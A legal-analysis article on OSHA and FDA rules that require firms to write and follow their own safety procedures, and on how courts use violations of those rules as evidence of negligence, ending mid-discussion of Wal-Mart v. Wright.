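# Safety programs that firms must write themselves: OSHA and FDA rules as tort precedents for frontier AI frameworks

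## What do these rules make a firm write, and when does breaking its own document break the law?

In most safety regulation, an agency writes instructions and firms follow them. A smaller group of American rules requires each firm to study its own hazards, write procedures for controlling them, and follow those procedures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, regulates chemical plants and machine repair this way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the same for the manufacture of medicines and medical devices, and recent frontier AI laws place a similar duty on developers of the most advanced AI models. A company's engineers draft these self-written programs, and its managers can revise them. Yet a company that departs from its program may be breaking federal law, and a person injured as a result may want to use the document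 as evidence before a jury.

For example, a refinery mechanic may have to open the casing of a pump that moves hot flammable liquid in order to replace a leaking seal. A motor that starts at the wrong moment, or liquid still under pressure inside, could maim or burn the mechanic. So the refinery keeps a written procedure for this pump, under which the mechanic stops the motor, closes the valves on either side, locks the valves and the circuit breaker, drains the casing, and then presses the start button to prove that nothing moves. No federal regulation mentions that pump or lists its valves, so the refinery worked out the steps itself.

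OSHA imposes a general duty in its rule on lockout/tagout, the practice of cutting off a machine's energy sources and locking or tagging them before anyone services it. Under OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), the text of 29 CFR 1910.147 as it stood that year, procedures "shall be developed, documented and utilized". The requirement to use the procedures gives the refinery's document its legal force. An employer whose mechanics routinely skip the draining step is not using its procedure and therefore violates the federal rule.

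If the plant holds enough dangerous material, the same repair also falls under OSHA's standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (PSM), 29 CFR 1910.119. The employer must "develop and implement safe work practices" for lockout and for opening equipment or piping, and those practices also apply to contractors' employees.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation* analysed this technique and sorted regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes the equipment or method, and a performance-based rule prescribes the result. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, at the planning stage. It requires firms to analyse their own risks and plan for them, but leaves the choice of measures largely to them. Coglianese and Lazer thought it best suited to industries whose firms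 differ widely and whose results the government cannot easily measure. Chemical plants fit that description well, since inspectors cannot directly measure the probability of an explosion. Real rules tend to combine these types. The lockout standard lets the employer decide the steps for each machine, but requires the fastening on a warning tag to have an unlocking strength of at least 50 pounds.

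### The documents that each rule demands

A lockout procedure must cover shutting down and isolating the machine, placing and removing the locks, and testing that they work. At least once a year, the employer must inspect the procedure to check that workers are following it. The inspector must be an authorized employee other than the one using the procedure. The employer must then certify the inspection in a second document that names the machine, the date, the employees and the inspector. This document may show that workers were not following the written procedure.

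PSM requires much more. It covers processes with listed chemicals above set quantities, and most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid. The employer must first compile written information on the chemicals, technology and equipment, including safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure. The main duties that build on this information are as follows.

| PSM duty | What the employer must produce | When the employer must do it or return to it |
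|---|---|---|
| Process hazard analysis, paragraph (e) | A team study that must "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards" | At least every five years |
| Operating procedures, (f) | Written instructions for start-up, normal running, emergencies and shutdown, with operating limits | Review as often as necessary; certify each year that they are current and accurate |
| Mechanical integrity, (j) | Written procedures for keeping vessels, piping, relief systems, controls and pumps sound, and a record of each inspection and test | As often as manufacturers' advice, good engineering practice and past experience call for |
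| Management of change, (l) | Written procedures for reviewing a change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures | Before any change except a like-for-like replacement |
| Incident investigation, (m) | A report on any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release | Begin within 48 hours; keep the report for five years |
| Compliance audit, (o) | A report on whether the procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them | At least every three years |

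A hazard analysis takes a team of five to twelve skilled engineers and managers four to six weeks, according to Judge Elrod in *Delek Refining, Limited v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2016).

FDA's rules on how firms must make drugs and devices are called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). The rules for medicines are in 21 CFR Part 211, which appears in the government's online code, the eCFR, as *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978). Section 211.22 gives a quality control unit the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished products, and requires the unit's responsibilities to be in writing. Section 211.100, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Written procedures; deviations* (2019), requires written production procedures "designed to assure" that the firm's drugs have the identity, strength, quality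 and purity they purport to have. Section 211.192, the eCFR's *Production record review*, requires the firm to thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy or failed batch, even if the batch has already left the factory, and to extend the investigation to other batches that may share the fault.

Until 2 February 2026, the device rules in Part 820 contained FDA's own list of required procedures. They now incorporate by reference ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, as FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains. A manufacturer must "document a quality management system that complies" with the applicable parts of that standard (eCFR, *Requirements for a quality management system*). FDA's stated aim, in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), was consistency with regulators elsewhere. Section numbers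 in older court decisions refer to the former text.

The change also opened more of the firm's paperwork to inspectors. FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (2026) lists management reviews, internal quality audits and supplier audits among the records that FDA may now examine but previously did not. But Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) notes that an older FDA policy against reviewing such audits in routine inspections was still marked as current on the agency's website the day after the new rule took effect.

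### Four kinds of breach

The regulator can act against a firm that has no plan, has an inadequate one, fails to follow a good one, or doesn't address problems its own reviews found. Some of these failures are much easier to prove than others.

The simplest violation is having no written plan. PSM employers must "develop and implement written operating procedures", lockout procedures must be "documented", and for drug production "there shall be written procedures". OSHA or FDA can cite a firm for the missing document alone, before anyone is hurt. Such citations are common. *OSHA Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) Standard*, from the trade magazine ISHN, counted 2,796 lockout citations in the year to September 2017, and the duties to establish a program and to develop and use procedures were among the provisions OSHA cited most.

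Disputes tend to be over whether the rule required a document at all. The lockout standard exempts simple machines from the writing requirement if they meet eight conditions, including a single energy source, a single lock and no past accident from unexpected start-up. A similar argument succeeded in a case about Delek Refining's plant in Tyler, Texas. Operators there had used a steam pipe to cool hot spots on the outside of a large vessel, and OSHA cited the company for having no management-of-change record. Employees testified that the practice went back thirty years. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears appeals from OSHA citations, vacated the citation in *Secretary of Labor v. Delek Refining, Ltd* (2015). It reasoned that a "change" must be something "new, different, and unfamiliar", so the practice had not triggered the duty to write anything.

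An inadequate plan is harder for the agency to act against, because the agency must judge the plan by a standard outside it. The rules are worded rather openly. A hazard analysis must be "appropriate to the complexity of the process", a lockout procedure must "clearly and specifically outline" its rules and techniques, and drug procedures must be "designed to assure" quality. OSHA still issues citations under such language. In June 2007, two years after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, it began a national inspection programme for refineries, and later reviewed the citations in *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017). Very few firms had left human factors out of their hazard analyses altogether. Most of the citations on that subject were for a specific problem that the analysis team had missed. At one plant, for example, workers had to crawl across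 a pipe rack to operate a bypass valve.

For equipment, the outside standard is "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). PSM employers must document that their equipment complies with such practices, but they choose which ones to apply. In *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016), Thomas Galassi, then OSHA's director of enforcement programs, explained to the agency's regional offices how to police that choice. Published codes count as RAGAGEP. A company's internal standards can also count, but only if they still represent generally accepted good practice, so a firm cannot weaken its obligations by writing its own standard. If a firm departs from a "shall" in the practice it has adopted, OSHA presumes a violation and hears the firm's explanation. Departing from a "should" creates no presumption, although the inspector may still ask whether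 the firm's alternative is sound.

### A good plan that the firm does not follow

Both OSHA and FDA can cite a firm for failing to follow its own written procedures. OSHA's rules require firms to act on what they write, using the verbs "implement" and "utilized", and the drug rules repeat "shall be followed" in section after section. RegDataLab's copy of FDA inspection data includes a standard entry under section 211.100(b) for procedures "not followed / documented". FDA's rule allows departures from written production procedures, but the firm must record and justify each one. The drug rules also state that a deviation from production time limits may be acceptable if it does not compromise quality.

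An OSHA citation also requires more than proof that someone skipped a step. On one of the Delek items, the administrative law judge found that the standard covered a safety unit, that Delek had not inspected it, that the company knew this, and that the failure exposed employees to the hazard. An employer is not automatically in violation because of a mechanic's lapse that it neither knew about nor could reasonably have known about.

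The harder case is a firm that breaks its own rule while satisfying everybody else's. Suppose a refinery's manual calls for testing relief valves every year, a published code would allow a longer interval, and the refinery misses a year. Galassi's memorandum deals with this directly. An employer that meets other accepted practices but not "their own more stringent internal requirements" may be citable under other parts of PSM, and he described how:

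- Skipping a stricter inspection or test can be a failure to "implement" written procedures under paragraph (j)(2).
- Running equipment outside limits that the firm set in its own safety information can be an uncorrected deficiency under (j)(5).
- Failing to complete an extra safeguard that the firm documented as an action to take, after a hazard analysis, an incident investigation or a change review, can violate the paragraph on that review.

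The law firm Foley & Lardner has objected that this leaves the employer unable to defend itself by pointing to a less stringent practice that it did meet. The objection describes the policy fairly, but the memorandum is less forceful than it suggests. Galassi told inspectors to "consider" citations, and OSHA acknowledges at the top of the memorandum that its interpretation letters cannot create new obligations for employers. The employer's duty has to come from the regulation, which requires the firm to carry out its written procedures, whether strict or lenient.

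A footnote to the Fifth Circuit's decision in Delek's appeal points to a limit. The uninspected unit kept hazardous vapours out of a control room. OSHA's lawyers argued, among other things, that it was "process equipment" because Delek had treated it as such. Judge Elrod did not need to decide the point but thought the argument unlikely to succeed, because paragraph (j) has a closed list of equipment and an employer's belief that something belongs on the list does not put it there. Taken with the memorandum, this suggests that a firm's stricter procedure can bind it on equipment that the regulation already covers, but probably not on anything else.

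### Findings left unresolved

A firm can commit this breach only if it did its review and wrote the problem down. After a hazard analysis, the employer must "promptly address" the team's findings and see that recommendations are "resolved in a timely manner". After an audit, it must "promptly determine and document an appropriate response" to each finding. It has a similar duty for incident reports, and a drug maker's record of an investigation must include "the conclusions and followup". In the refinery programme, the lack of a system for resolving recommendations was a leading cause of citations over hazard analyses. Many of the unresolved recommendations were more than five years old.

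OSHA can cite such failures, but the Delek case shows that the agency can act too late. Delek bought the Tyler refinery from Crown Central in April 2005. OSHA inspected it in 2008 and cited Delek that August. The administrative law judge found sixteen open items from six hazard analyses, the earliest from 1994, and ten more from a 2005 audit. All of these reviews took place under the previous owner. Delek argued that the items were Crown Central's responsibility and that the citations came too late, because the Occupational Safety and Health Act bars citations more than six months after "the occurrence of any violation". In 2015 a divided Review Commission rejected both arguments. The majority held that the duty attaches to the process, so it passed to Delek in the sale, and that the violation continued each day the danger went unaddressed.

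In December 2016 the Fifth Circuit vacated both citations. Judge Elrod reasoned that a violation "occurs" when the employer fails to act promptly, and that the six-month limit runs from then. The court left open whether a violation might continue from day to day under a rule that requires an employer to remove a hazard, but it did not read the two paragraphs at issue as that kind of rule. OSHA's lawyers had conceded that an employer can resolve a recommendation by adopting it or by justifiably declining it, and the court concluded that the employer "is under no obligation to actually implement that recommendation". The court did not decide whether Delek was responsible for its predecessor's omissions. It upheld the $6,300 citation for the uninspected unit by deferring to OSHA's reading of its own ambiguous rule, a form of deference that the Supreme Court narrowed in Kisor v. Wilkie (2019).

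The decision leaves OSHA more room than the outcome suggests. Judge Elrod expressly preserved the discovery rule, which OSHA's lawyers had not raised. Under that rule, the agency may cite an uncorrected violation within six months of when it discovered the facts or should have discovered them. The court also did not decide how long an employer has before a response stops being "timely"; the Labor Department had argued in an earlier case for one to two years. The ruling is binding only for OSHA citations within the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Louisiana Law Blog contrasts the six-month limit on OSHA citations with the five-year limit for violations of the Clean Air Act, the statute behind the Environmental Protection Agency's parallel accident-prevention rule for chemical plants.

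The court's remark about implementation also needs some care, because the hazard-analysis paragraph also requires the employer to "complete actions as soon as possible", and the audit paragraph requires it to document "that deficiencies have been corrected". The more natural reading is that a firm may reject a recommendation for good reasons but must carry out any action it decides on. Galassi's memorandum is consistent with this. OSHA's 2017 refinery guidance gives employers less latitude, describing resolution as either carrying out the recommendation or documenting a determination that no actual hazard exists.

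### How a sound medicine becomes "adulterated"

Under FDA's rules, a violation can also change the legal status of the product. The federal statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, treats a drug as adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it "do not conform to" current good manufacturing practice. If an operator skips a mixing check that the firm's procedure calls for, the law can treat the batch as adulterated even if every tablet has the right dose. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* states that calling a drug adulterated for this reason "does not mean that there is necessarily something wrong with the drug", and the agency usually advises patients not to interrupt their treatment. A separate paragraph of the statute applies the same idea to devices.

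The law regulates the manufacturing process because testing a small sample would miss most quality problems. In FDA's example, a manufacturer might test 100 tablets from a batch of two million. FDA can ask a court to order the seizure of the goods or forbid further violations without direct evidence of a defect. It can also bring criminal cases. The word "adulterated" is more awkward in a private lawsuit. *Excluding Regulatory Violations from Defect Cases* (2011), a defence-side article in For The Defense, called it "a loaded term", arguing that jurors who hear it will assume the product itself was faulty.

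### From a violation to a lawsuit

Citations and seizures are government remedies that don't compensate anyone. An injured person needs their own claim, usually for negligence, which has four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of reasonable care; the defendant breached it; the breach caused the injury, both in fact and closely enough for the law to count it; and the plaintiff suffered actual harm. Suppose the mechanic at the refinery pump works for an outside contractor and burns an arm because nobody drained the casing. (The refinery's own employees would normally have to accept workers' compensation instead of suing their employer.) The mechanic could offer the refinery's written procedure, and the OSHA rule that gives it force, as proof of breach.

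The effect of that proof depends on the state. Under negligence per se, breaking certain safety laws is itself a failure of reasonable care, so the jury does not consider whether a careful firm might have acted the same way. Section 14 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts sets out the usual conditions: the law aims to prevent the kind of accident that happened, it protects the class of people to which the victim belongs, and the defendant has no recognised excuse. Under the weaker rule, the violation is only evidence of negligence, and jurors may still find that the refinery took reasonable care. Under either rule, the mechanic must also prove causation and harm. For OSHA rules, Congress included a savings clause that leaves employers' existing common-law liabilities unchanged, and courts have drawn different conclusions from it.

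The kind of breach also affects how easily the mechanic can prove causation. If the refinery had a good procedure and ignored it, the mechanic can point to the missing step in the document and show fairly directly that the undrained casing led to the burn. If it had no procedure, the mechanic must first show what a reasonable one would have contained. If the procedure was inadequate, the mechanic needs much the same proof, generally from an expert. An unresolved finding may be strong evidence that the refinery knew of the danger, but the firm could have had good reasons to decline the recommendation, so the mechanic would still have to show that a reasonable refinery would have acted on it in time to prevent the burn.

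## Does an OSHA violation prove negligence?

An OSHA violation usually helps to prove negligence but does not prove it on its own. Most American courts let the jury hear about the violation and decide how much weight to give it. A minority treat it as negligence in itself, and a few have kept it from the jury. Much of the disagreement comes from the savings clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (29 U.S.C. 653(b)(4)).

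### The savings clause, phrase by phrase

The sentence opens with "nothing in this chapter shall be construed to", so it is an instruction about how to read the Act. It does not directly govern how state courts may use OSHA's rules in their own negligence law, and some judges have relied on that distinction.

The Act may not be read to "supersede or in any manner affect any workmen's compensation law". Courts agree that if the compensation system bars an employee from suing the employer, an OSHA violation does not remove that bar. They also agree that the Act gives nobody a right to sue for a violation alone, so the plaintiff must have a claim under some other law.

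The disputed clause bars judges from reading the Act to "enlarge or diminish or affect in any other manner" the "rights, duties, or liabilities of employers and employees" under common law or statute. "Enlarge" and "diminish" suggest a change in how much an employer owes. "Affect in any other manner" is far broader, and could cover a change in how a plaintiff proves a case. The clause also lists "liabilities" as well as "duties", and a rule might change an employer's liability without changing its duty.

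The clause's closing words limit it to "injuries, diseases, or death of employees" arising from their work. As worded, it does not apply to a suit by a neighbour or a customer, who faces a different obstacle.

### A standard for a duty that already exists

Many of the leading decisions concern railways, because the Federal Employers' Liability Act (FELA) lets railway workers sue their employers for negligence. Under FELA, a jury normally reduces an award by the worker's share of the blame, but it may not do so if the railway's breach of a "statute enacted for the safety of employees" contributed to the injury.

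Both points arose in the First Circuit's *Michael Pratico v. Portland Terminal Company* (1985), the leading decision for treating an OSHA violation as negligence per se. Pratico's crew was replacing bearings on a railway car, which meant lifting a heavy box off the axle. The railway owned proper jacks but also used a homemade lever about ten and a half feet long, and Pratico sat on the end of it to hold the box up. The box dropped and the lever threw him into the air, leaving him permanently disabled. OSHA's rule on jacks required workers to block or otherwise secure a load immediately after raising it. The trial judge decided that the lever was not a "jack" and struck the OSHA evidence. The jury assessed damages at $227,000 but put 80% of the blame on Pratico, which left him about $45,000.

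Judge Bownes, writing for the majority, held that the lever was a jack and that breaking the rule could be negligence per se. He reasoned that the railway's duty of care came from FELA, and the OSHA rule only specified what that duty required when a load was raised. Negligence per se, in his view, makes the regulation "irrefutable evidence" that the conduct was unreasonable, rather than making reasonable conduct unreasonable. He also held that an OSHA rule counts as a safety statute under FELA, so Pratico could recover in full. The court ordered a new trial because no jury had yet found a violation.

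Bownes explained the savings clause using a 1969 letter from Laurence Silberman, then the Labor Department's chief lawyer. An insurance-management society had worried that injured employees might bypass workers' compensation by suing in federal court. Silberman replied that the bill would not affect the existing law on compensation "or private tort actions". Bownes took this as evidence that Congress had only wanted to keep a new federal right to sue from competing with compensation.

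Chief Judge Campbell dissented on a narrower ground. Nobody at the Labor Department had ever interpreted the jack rule to cover such a lever, and he thought it harsh to take away a railway's defence because it had broken a rule it could not have known applied. His objection would apply to many OSHA rules, since negligence per se leaves the defendant little to argue except whether the rule covered the situation.

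Seven years later, the Third Circuit rejected the majority's reading in *Ries v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1992). Ries, an Amtrak machinist, hurt his ankle when he slipped on a worn concrete step with a missing tread, which violated an OSHA rule on stairs. The jury assessed the damages at $37,130 and put 75% of the blame on Ries, but the trial judge treated the violation as negligence per se and awarded him the full sum. On appeal, Judge Cowen cut the award to $9,282.50 to reflect Ries's share of the blame. Even if negligence per se did not "enlarge" the railway's liability, he wrote, the court was "hard pressed to say that it would not 'affect' liability". He gave the Silberman letter little weight because its author was not a legislator and had answered only the question put to him.

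Cowen's reading fits the words better, but his figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The increase from $9,282.50 to $37,130 came from FELA's special ban on reducing the award, which ordinary negligence law does not have. As Campbell pointed out in his dissent, negligence per se made little difference by itself in Pratico's case, because the jury had found the railway negligent without the OSHA evidence, which the judge had struck.

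The same dispute over reductions arose in *Michael Waller versus Kansas City Southern Railway Company*, decided by Louisiana's Second Circuit Court of Appeal in November 2025. Waller, an electrician, leaned on a 3,000-pound fan housing in a repair shop, and it tipped over and crushed his foot. The jury assessed damages at about $5.38 million, put 20% of the blame on Waller, and found that the railway had violated a crane-training standard incorporated into OSHA's rules. The trial judge then declared the standard a safety statute and refused to deduct the 20%, worth more than $1 million. The appeal court held that this was a mistake because the lawyers had agreed to keep negligence per se from the jury, and the judge could not introduce it afterwards to change the result. The court expressly declined to decide whether an OSHA rule is a safety statute, so the question that divided the First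 and Third Circuits remains open in that court.

### Does negligence per se enlarge liability?

A case from a small Wisconsin farm tests Bownes's argument without the complication of FELA. Sharon Taft, who did chores for Doane Derricks, fell from a stack of hay bales through an unguarded chute to the barn floor. The trial judge based the jury instructions on the Act's general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm. Jurors had to find Derricks negligent if the barn was not free of such hazards. They put 55% of the fault on him.

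The Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *Sharon Louise Taft v. Doane Derricks and American Family Mutual Insurance Company* (2000) ordered a new trial on liability. Judge Hoover explained that under the common law, Derricks could have argued that he had no reason to foresee the fall, or that other farmers stacked hay the same way. The jury instruction removed the first argument and could have made the second irrelevant, so Derricks could have lost even if he had acted as a reasonable farmer would. Wisconsin also requires some sign that the legislature meant a statute to support civil liability, and the savings clause was evidence against that intent. Year after year, Congress had also barred OSHA from spending money to enforce its rules on most farms with ten or fewer employees, so the jury had held Derricks to a duty that OSHA could not have enforced against him.

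The argument against negligence per se is easy to make for the general duty clause, because the clause names no particular precaution. A rule that a raised load must be blocked at once is much closer to what a careful employer would do anyway, but the two can still differ. Negligence per se changes the outcome in exactly those cases where a jury, free to choose, would have excused the violation. Connecticut's Supreme Court made essentially this point in Wendland v. Ridgefield Construction Services (1981), reasoning that the standard of care largely decides who is liable, so a jury instruction that replaces the standard affects liability. Bownes was right that the duty stays the same, but the OSH Act's savings clause also covers "liabilities."

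The First Circuit borrowed a better reply from earlier Fifth Circuit decisions. Tort law already treated breaches of many safety laws as negligence per se before OSHA existed, so on this view the older doctrine changes the outcome, rather than the Act itself. A court that gave OSHA rules less force than a building code would be singling them out, and might even "diminish" the rights of injured people. This is a fairly good answer to the objection about new rights to sue. The argument about "diminish" is less convincing, because before 1970 there were no OSHA rules to break, and a plaintiff who may use them only as evidence is no worse off than before. On balance, the Act's text favours treating a violation only as evidence of negligence. A state legislature, however, can decide as a matter of its own law that breaking its own safety rules is negligence.

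### One more piece of evidence

Judge Alvin Rubin stated the evidence-only rule in the Fifth Circuit's *Melerine v. Avondale Shipyards, Inc.* (1981), writing that OSHA regulations are evidence of the care that employers owe, but "neither create an implied cause of action nor establish negligence per se". Other courts have repeated that sentence ever since.

The Fourth Circuit adopted that sentence in *Charles A. Albrecht v. Baltimore & Ohio R.R. Co* (1987). Albrecht had wrenched his back on a makeshift ladder he climbed to read a meter. The trial judge read OSHA rules to the jurors and told them to treat the rules as "one more piece of evidence on the issue of negligence", neither conclusive nor binding. The appeal court ordered a new trial for other reasons but approved the substance of this instruction. It suggested that a judge should instead point to the particular regulation and tell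 jurors that they may consider a violation, if they find one, as evidence of negligence.

Both the First and Fourth Circuits drew on Provenza v. American Export Lines (1963), an older case about an injured dockworker. The safety regulation in that case came with a statement that it was not meant to place additional duties on shipowners. The Fourth Circuit still let the jury consider the regulation because it supplied "a standard of safety, not a new duty". Bownes quoted the passage to support negligence per se, but the court in Provenza had only let the jury weigh the regulation.

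In July 2025 the Fourth Circuit confirmed this practice in *Robbie G. Plyler v. Russell F. Cox*. Plyler stepped into an opening in the floor of a grain bin on a North Carolina farm while the auger underneath was running, and he lost his right leg below the knee. The farm's managers had decided to cut out the centre safety bar over the opening to improve the flow of grain. Plyler could sue the farm because it carried no workers' compensation insurance. The trial judge allowed a farm-safety expert to discuss OSHA's rules and told the jurors to use them "as guidance". The judge added that a violation could be evidence of negligence but was not negligence in itself. The jury awarded Plyler $2 million and his wife $500,000. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict and, relying on Albrecht's case, found no error in the use of the rules.

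Plyler's trial suggests that the evidence-only rule hurts plaintiffs less than its name implies. Jurors still learn that a federal agency had written a rule about the danger that caused the injury. The defendant may argue that the rule was ill-suited to the job or that the defendant's other precautions were just as good. Under negligence per se, those arguments would usually not excuse the violation.

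### Keeping the rule from the jury

Judge Nygaard agreed with the result in Ries's case but thought the majority should have gone further. He argued that if the words "affect in any other manner" rule out negligence per se, they must also rule out using a violation as evidence, since a plaintiff offers evidence only to affect liability. The Third Circuit majority answered in a footnote that only the inferences the jury draws affect liability, not the violation itself.

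That answer is weak, and Nygaard had the stronger argument about consistency. But his position fits poorly with how courts treat private safety codes. The First Circuit noted that OSHA copied every provision of its jack rule word for word from a 1943 code by the American National Standards Institute, a private body. Courts often let juries consider such codes as evidence of what careful firms do. If a jury may read the 1943 code, it is hard to see how reading the same sentences in a federal regulation could unlawfully change the employer's liability.

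Arizona's courts excluded OSHA rules for a different reason. In Pruett v. Precision Plumbing (1976), a plastering subcontractor's worker who fell four storeys from an unfinished office building sued the owner and the general contractor. He argued that OSHA rules made the general contractor responsible for its subcontractors' safety. The court relied on the savings clause to reject the rules as a binding standard. It also refused to admit them as evidence, because Arizona did not then recognise duties that a firm keeps after handing work to a contractor. *The Use of OSHA Regulations in Negligence Cases* (Loose and Brown, 2000) argued that this reasoning no longer held once the state's Supreme Court recognised such duties in 1990 and 1992. Loose and Brown ran a firm that represents injured people, but their account of the court's reasoning does not depend on their sympathies.

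### The 2000 count and what has changed

Loose and Brown's article in the magazine Arizona Attorney also reports that eight states treated an OSHA violation as negligence per se, 25 admitted it as some evidence, and five (Arizona, California, Maryland, Michigan and Mississippi) excluded it. They took these figures from a 1990 treatise by Mark Rothstein, so the count was ten years old when the article appeared. It also classifies several states in ways that do not match the court decisions.

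| Entry in the 2000 article | What the decisions show |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin: negligence per se | The Wisconsin Court of Appeals had rejected negligence per se three months earlier, in Taft's case |
| Colorado: negligence per se | The Wisconsin judges cited Canape v. Peterson (Colorado, 1995) as a decision against it |
| Indiana: negligence per se | In Hebel v. Conrail (1985), a railway case, the state's Supreme Court overturned a decision allowing such an instruction |
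| Fifth Circuit: negligence per se | Judge Rubin's opening paragraph in Melerine's case rejects it |
| District of Columbia, as a federal circuit: negligence per se | The article cites Ceco Corp. v. Coleman (1982), which came from the District's local appeals court |
| California: exclusion | An amended statute took effect in January 2000 |

The Fifth Circuit entry has some basis. Rubin's opening sentence is categorical, but he then applied the usual test for negligence per se, which Melerine failed because he was outside the group that the rules protected. That step would have been unnecessary if an OSHA violation could never be negligence per se. A year later, in Rabon v. Automatic Fasteners (1982), another panel of the same court wrote that a violation could be negligence per se "in appropriate circumstances". Loose and Brown could fairly have listed the Fifth Circuit as divided.

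California changed its position in 1999, when the legislature amended section 6304.5 of the state's Labor Code. The old section kept California's workplace safety rules out of injury suits, except those between an employee and their own employer. The state's Supreme Court interpreted the new wording in Elsner v. Uveges (2004), a roofer's suit against a general contractor. Under its interpretation, plaintiffs may now use the state's safety rules against outside firms as they would use any other safety law, including to support negligence per se. The section still keeps the regulator's citations, and its decisions not to issue one, out of such suits.

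After all these changes, the majority rule is still that an OSHA violation is only evidence of negligence, and the majority is probably larger than the count suggested. A decision about a fixed OSHA rule does not settle what happens when a firm breaks procedures it wrote itself.

### Whom the rules protect

Even in a state that accepts negligence per se, the plaintiff must belong to the class of people whom the rule protects. A firm's own employees do, although workers' compensation usually stops them from suing that firm. The disputes are mostly about whether the rule also protects contractors' workers.

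Anthony Melerine was a welder for Technical Sea Services on a cargo ship conversion, and another contractor, Avondale, supplied the ship's crane operator. Melerine climbed a scaffold to guide the crane's lifting line by hand. When he pulled the snagged load free, the line hit the scaffold and he fell. An OSHA rule required a tag line, a rope that lets a worker steer a load from a safe distance. The Fifth Circuit held that OSHA rules protect only an employer's own employees, so the tag line rule defined what Technical owed Melerine, not what Avondale did, and Avondale won the case.

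Three years later the Sixth Circuit took the opposite view in Teal v. E.I. DuPont de Nemours (1984). According to Quimbee's case summary, Richard Teal worked for a construction company that DuPont had hired to dismantle equipment at its plant, and he fell from a fixed ladder that he said did not meet OSHA's requirements. The Sixth Circuit, applying Tennessee law, held that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on negligence per se. As Loose and Brown describe the decision, an employer's duty under OSHA extends to every employee who works in its facility, including employees of an independent contractor.

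The Act's wording partly supports both courts. The general duty clause requires an employer to protect "his employees", but the neighbouring provision, which requires employers to comply with OSHA's specific standards, does not contain those words. Rubin acknowledged the argument from this difference in a footnote, but he thought the Act's other provisions and its history suggested that the duty covered only the employer's own workers. He also feared confusion if several employers were responsible for the same worker's safety.

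The Fifth Circuit has since abandoned that view for OSHA citations. On a rainy morning in 2015, a subcontractor's owner at a library site in Austin moved workers away from an unsupported 12-foot wall of soil. The general contractor's superintendent told him to send them back, and OSHA cited both firms. The Fifth Circuit's *Acosta v. Hensel Phelps Construction Co* (2018) held that OSHA may cite a firm that controls a site even if the danger threatens only another firm's employees. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Upholds OSHA’s Multi-Employer Citation Policy*, seven other federal appeals courts had already rejected challenges to this policy. When the case returned to the agency, the administrative law judge in OSHRC's *Hensel Phelps Construction Co* said the ruling reversed the court's position in Melerine's case.

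The change helps a contractor's worker who wants damages, but it is not conclusive. It undermines Rubin's reason for placing such workers outside the protected class, but not his separate statement that OSHA violations are only evidence. The decision also concerned a general contractor in control of the site, which Avondale was not. Finally, the court reached its result by deferring to OSHA's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), but left in place earlier decisions that had relied on it.

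The contractor's mechanic who burned an arm at the refinery pump would therefore have a good argument under Teal's case and a reasonable one in the Fifth Circuit, especially if the refinery controlled the valves and the circuit breaker. The mechanic could also point out that PSM expressly covers contractors' employees.

An OSHA violation helps an injured bystander less than an injured worker. Suppose the same repair starts a fire that burns a passing driver. The savings clause would not block the driver's claim, since it concerns injuries to employees. But Congress wrote the Act to protect workers, so the driver would probably fail the protected-class test for negligence per se. The driver could still offer the OSHA rule as evidence of what a careful refinery does. Rubin noted in Melerine's case that a plaintiff may use a regulation this way even when it cannot establish negligence per se.

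Courts have been warier of OSHA evidence when an injured worker sues the company that made the machine, which OSHA does not regulate as a manufacturer. In Minichello v. U.S. Industries (1985), the Sixth Circuit held that OSHA rules cannot show that a product is unreasonably dangerous. Manufacturers can still use OSHA material in their defense. Bloomberg Law's *11th Cir. Allows Safety Orders as Proof in Product Defect Suits* (February 2026) reported that a former mill worker had lost an appeal over an OSHA judge's opinion, which the trial court had allowed as evidence in his suit against a machine manufacturer. The worker had wanted to limit its use, presumably because it gave the jury a reason to blame the mill.

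## Does a plan the firm wrote itself set the legal standard?

OSHA wrote the rule that workers must block a raised load at once, but the refinery's own engineers wrote the rule that a mechanic must drain the pump casing before opening it. If the refinery skips that step and the mechanic is burned, the mechanic will want the court to treat the refinery's procedure as the legal standard. Courts generally refuse to do this with rules that a company adopted voluntarily, although they usually let jurors read them. The mechanic's argument is stronger if a regulation required the firm to write and follow the procedure. The law on how far that argument goes differs between coal mining and railways.

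### Company rules that no law requires

The usual starting point is the Indiana Supreme Court's decision in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002). Ruth Ann Wright had fallen in a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart. The store's manual told employees to clean up spills immediately, put out safety cones and never leave a spill unattended. Both sides agreed to let the jury see the manual, although they disputed whether it applied outdoors. The trial judge told jurors that they could consider any violation of the manual in deciding whether Wal-Mart was negligent, and added that a violation tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary. The jury assessed the damages at $600,000 and put 30% of the fault on Wright, which left her $420,000.

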